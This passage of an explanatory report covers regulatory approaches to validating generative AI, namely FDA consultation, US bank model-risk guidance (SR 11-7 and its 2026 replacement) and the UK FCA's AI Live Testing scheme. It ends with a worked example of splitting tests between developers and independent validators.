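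The FDA deliberately left open whether its ideas fit current law. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before sale do, but that those for monitoring may require new powers. Under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative product can get worse without anyone deliberately changing it. Before the paper appeared, Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its review routes.

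Another idea is for a model's developer to voluntarily give the FDA a confidential file about its training data, known failures in health care and plans for announcing updates. Device makers could then refer to the file without seeing its contents. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that this would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe. The promise to announce updates would help companies like UpDoc. But the FDA mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose", and a large AI company may see little reason to open its records for a small medical customer.

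### After the comments closed

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Reuter (2026) reported on 3 November that the agency plans to develop policy on the subject, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

The law firm Covington (2026) thinks formal guidance could still be several steps away. It notes that the FDA authorised its first predetermined change control plans in 2020, years before Congress explicitly gave it the power to do so and the agency wrote guidance. If generative AI follows the same course, individual clearances will give makers their first indication of what the FDA expects. UpDoc's is the obvious one to study, but few details of its testing are public.

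## Independent model validation in banks

The FDA has asked whether outside bodies should hold secret tests for medical devices. American bank supervisors answered a similar question years ago. They wanted models to be checked by people who had neither built nor used them, and who had enough authority to stop the bank from using them. These validators can work for the same bank, provided they have no stake in the result.

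### What the 2011 guidance asked for

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described this approach in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which bankers usually call SR 11-7 after the Federal Reserve's reference number. The guidance defines a model as a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into "quantitative estimates". This includes a program that estimates a borrower's chance of default, but probably not a chatbot that drafts replies to complaints, because the chatbot produces text. The supervisors added in a footnote that banks should control such tools rigorously too.

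Developers were expected to do a lot of testing themselves, including trying extreme inputs and looking for situations in which the model performed poorly. This is close to failure-surfacing evaluation. Validators then examined the model in three ways.

| Part of validation | What validators do | Example for a loan default model |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Review the design, data and assumptions, and test how small changes in the inputs affect the output | Ask whether data from salaried borrowers suits self-employed ones |
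| Ongoing monitoring | Check that the model still works as intended, compare it with other models, and study cases where staff overrule it | Find out why loan officers keep rejecting applicants the model approves |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predictions with what happened | Count the defaults |

The main form of outcomes analysis is back-testing, which compares a model's predictions with actual results from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200 people, will default within a year. If defaults were independent, the number would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of years. The real range is wider because a recession hits many borrowers at once. If 260 people default, the validators have to find out why. They might discover that 50 of the 60 extra defaults were among the self-employed, which would give the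 developers a failure mode to fix.

The supervisors did not accept a good score on held-out data as a substitute for back-testing. Held-out loans often come from the same years as the loans used to build the model, so testing on them can't show how the model performs when conditions change. But the bank in the example had to wait a year for its back-testing results. The supervisors therefore also recommended early warning measures, which in this case might include missed first payments.

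### Effective challenge

The guidance calls the validators' job "effective challenge", meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get the model changed. Effective challenge depends on the validators' incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch has the wrong incentives. One who doesn't understand lending may miss an absurd assumption, and one whom managers can ignore may find a fault but be unable to get it fixed.

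If validation found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight limits, until the problems were fixed. Developers and users could do some of the validation work themselves, but an independent party had to review it critically and do more checks. The supervisors also suggested judging validators' influence by how often the bank had changed a model because of their findings, which is a better test than an organisation chart.

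*Move Your Model Risk Management From Policy to Practice*, published in Bank Director about five years after the guidance appeared, reported that most banks struggled to put the guidance into practice, starting with deciding what counted as a model. Banks also had trouble recruiting staff. The article draws on the experience of practitioners who work with banks rather than on a survey, so it doesn't show how many banks had effective validators.

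### The 2026 replacement leaves out generative AI

On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Any method that fits the definition | Only complex methods, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them |
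| Which banks | All that the two agencies supervised, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with extra controls if it wasn't feasible | Usual, with exceptions such as urgent business need |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The new version of the guidance still includes effective challenge, but supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

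The agencies excluded generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", so banks have to choose their own controls for them. In its notice of the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI. By June, regulators were questioning banks privately but not yet telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes the OCC, which lists validation as one of the difficulties with advanced AI because the industry's methods are still developing.

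The OCC then issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November, which applies mainly to generative systems and agents. It uses the term "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI. The OCC (2026) suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation. It also points out that a simple rule-based agent with permission to move money could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. This sensible point exposes a weakness in the April definition, which excludes many rule-based systems.

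Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that the framework creates no new requirements for banks. Examiners may consider whether a bank monitors rare events that could do serious harm as well as average performance. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group published similar material for examiners in September, including questions, documents and risk tiers, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. So an American bank launching a chatbot today can expect questions about its testing, but the federal guidance on model risk doesn't call for independent validation of the chatbot.

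### Testing alongside the regulator in the UK

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gets involved earlier. In its AI Live Testing scheme, firms that are ready to use AI with real customers or businesses work on their testing with the regulator and Advai, a London company specialising in AI testing. Firms that are still experimenting can use the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox instead.

The FCA proposed the scheme in April 2025 and began working with the first group that October. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA Feedback Statement 25/5 AI Live Testing* (2025) describes plans for two groups of about five to ten firms each. The FCA (2026) lists the members of both.

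| | Firms | Uses include |
|---|---|---|
| First group, from October 2025 | Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows, Snorkl | Resolving debts, financial advice, handling complaints |
| Second group, from April 2026 | Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Lloyds Banking Group (Scottish Widows), Palindrome, UBS | Investment support, explaining credit scores, payments by AI agents, detecting money laundering |

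The work covers how firms evaluate their systems, who is responsible for them, and how firms manage risks and monitor live use, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. The FCA's announcements name the firms and their uses of AI but give no failure rates, pass marks or examples of faults. The FCA promised a report on good and poor practice for later in 2026. In *FS25/5* (2025), its response to comments on the proposal, it also promised an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

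Even good results would call for some caution, because firms apply to take part and the FCA selects them, so the participants are probably better prepared than most firms. The scheme also differs from independent validation because the FCA and Advai offer firms guidance while they develop and release a system. A regulator that has helped to design a test may find it awkward to criticise the test later.

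### Why developers need someone to check their work

Developers tend to test for the failures they have thought of, which they have usually already tried to prevent. Suppose a product has 50 failure modes and the developers' test cases reveal 40 of them. Validators know the product less well, so their own cases reveal only 30. If the failures each team misses are unrelated, the validators will find about six of the ten that the developers missed. If they only rerun the developers' cases, they will find none of the ten. In practice, the two teams tend to miss the same failures, particularly when they work from the same written requirements, so the validators would probably find fewer than six.

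Developers also want their product to pass and, like the makers of AI scribes, can unintentionally tune it to their own tests. Users are not a reliable check either. The 2011 guidance warns that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a lending team with sales targets will complain about a model that rejects good customers much sooner than about one that approves bad ones.

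*Model Risk Governance*, a set of lecture notes (Osterrieder, 2025), cites the "London Whale" affair at JPMorgan Chase. Traders there changed a model of value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should rarely exceed, and the change reduced the risk they reported. This is a good example of why people shouldn't control the measure that limits them. However, the bank's own model reviewers had approved the new version. A separate review protects a bank only if the reviewers have the time and courage to test the model properly.

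### Why validators can't do all the testing

A validator who first sees a product just before launch may find a fault that the developers can no longer easily fix. Imagine that a bank spends nine months building an assistant for customers who have missed a loan payment. To save time, the assistant reads a summary of each account instead of the full record. In the ninth month, the validators discover that the summary leaves out existing payment plans, so the assistant asks for missed payments from customers who are paying as agreed. The developers have to rebuild the part of the product on which everything else depends, when one test case in the first month would have revealed the problem.

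By then managers may also have announced a launch date, and they will be tempted to settle for warning staff about a problem instead of fixing it.

Validators also have less knowledge to work with. The 2011 guidance says that outside reviewers need time to understand a bank's data and systems, and that developers and users may be the best people to do some of the work. A fault like AI Consult's repeating pop-ups is easy to miss in documents and test results if nobody watches the product in use.

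The other problem is how often the assistant changes. If the developers change it every two weeks, they will produce 26 versions in a year, and an annual review would examine only one. Validators can't study every version in depth, but an automated harness can test them all.

### Dividing the work

The bank in the example could split the testing between the two teams.

| | Developers | Validators |
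|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Write most of the open set | Add some cases to the open set, and write and keep the locked set |
| Pass marks | Propose them | Approve them before testing starts |
| Timing | Run the open set every night and after each change | Run the locked set before launch and before major changes |
| Severe failure | Fix it and add a regression test | Block the release until it is fixed |

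The validators join in the first month, when they can still influence the design. They contribute 100 of the 400 open cases, including customers who already have a payment plan. The developers see the assistant fail these cases that night and give it access to the full record.

Three months later the assistant passes every open case, and the validators run 300 locked ones. The most severe failure would be to tell a customer that a new plan is in place but save the wrong plan or none at all, because the customer could fall further behind without knowing it. To pass, the assistant must never do this. It fails six cases, all involving customers who agree to one payment date and then ask for another.

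The validators block the release. They describe the failure mode to the developers but don't share the cases. The developers write 40 cases of their own, find that the assistant saves the first date mentioned, and fix the error. The validators then run 300 new locked cases, and the assistant passes them all.

That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. If the assistant arranges 1,000 plans a week, as many as ten could be wrong. The bank therefore also uses software to compare the date in each confirmation message with the date in its database, and the validators read a random sample of live conversations.

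Only major changes have to go back to the validators. The developers can rely on their own regression tests when they reword a greeting, but if they switch to a new language model or allow the product to waive fees, the validators should run the locked set again. The two teams should agree in advance on which changes are major, because developers in a hurry will be inclined to classify major changes as minor.

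Someone will eventually want to launch despite a failed test. The 2011 guidance let control staff grant temporary exceptions, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation and limits on the model's use. Under such an exception, the bank might offer the assistant to 200 customers for a month and have an employee confirm every plan. The head of lending shouldn't decide whether to grant the exception, since the launch probably counts towards their targets.

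A small health company can't afford a validation department, but it can copy the most useful parts. For example, the maker of an AI that renews prescriptions could pay two outside pharmacists to write 100 test cases, keep them secret and run them before each major release. The company would also have to agree in writing, before seeing any results, which failures would let the pharmacists stop the release.
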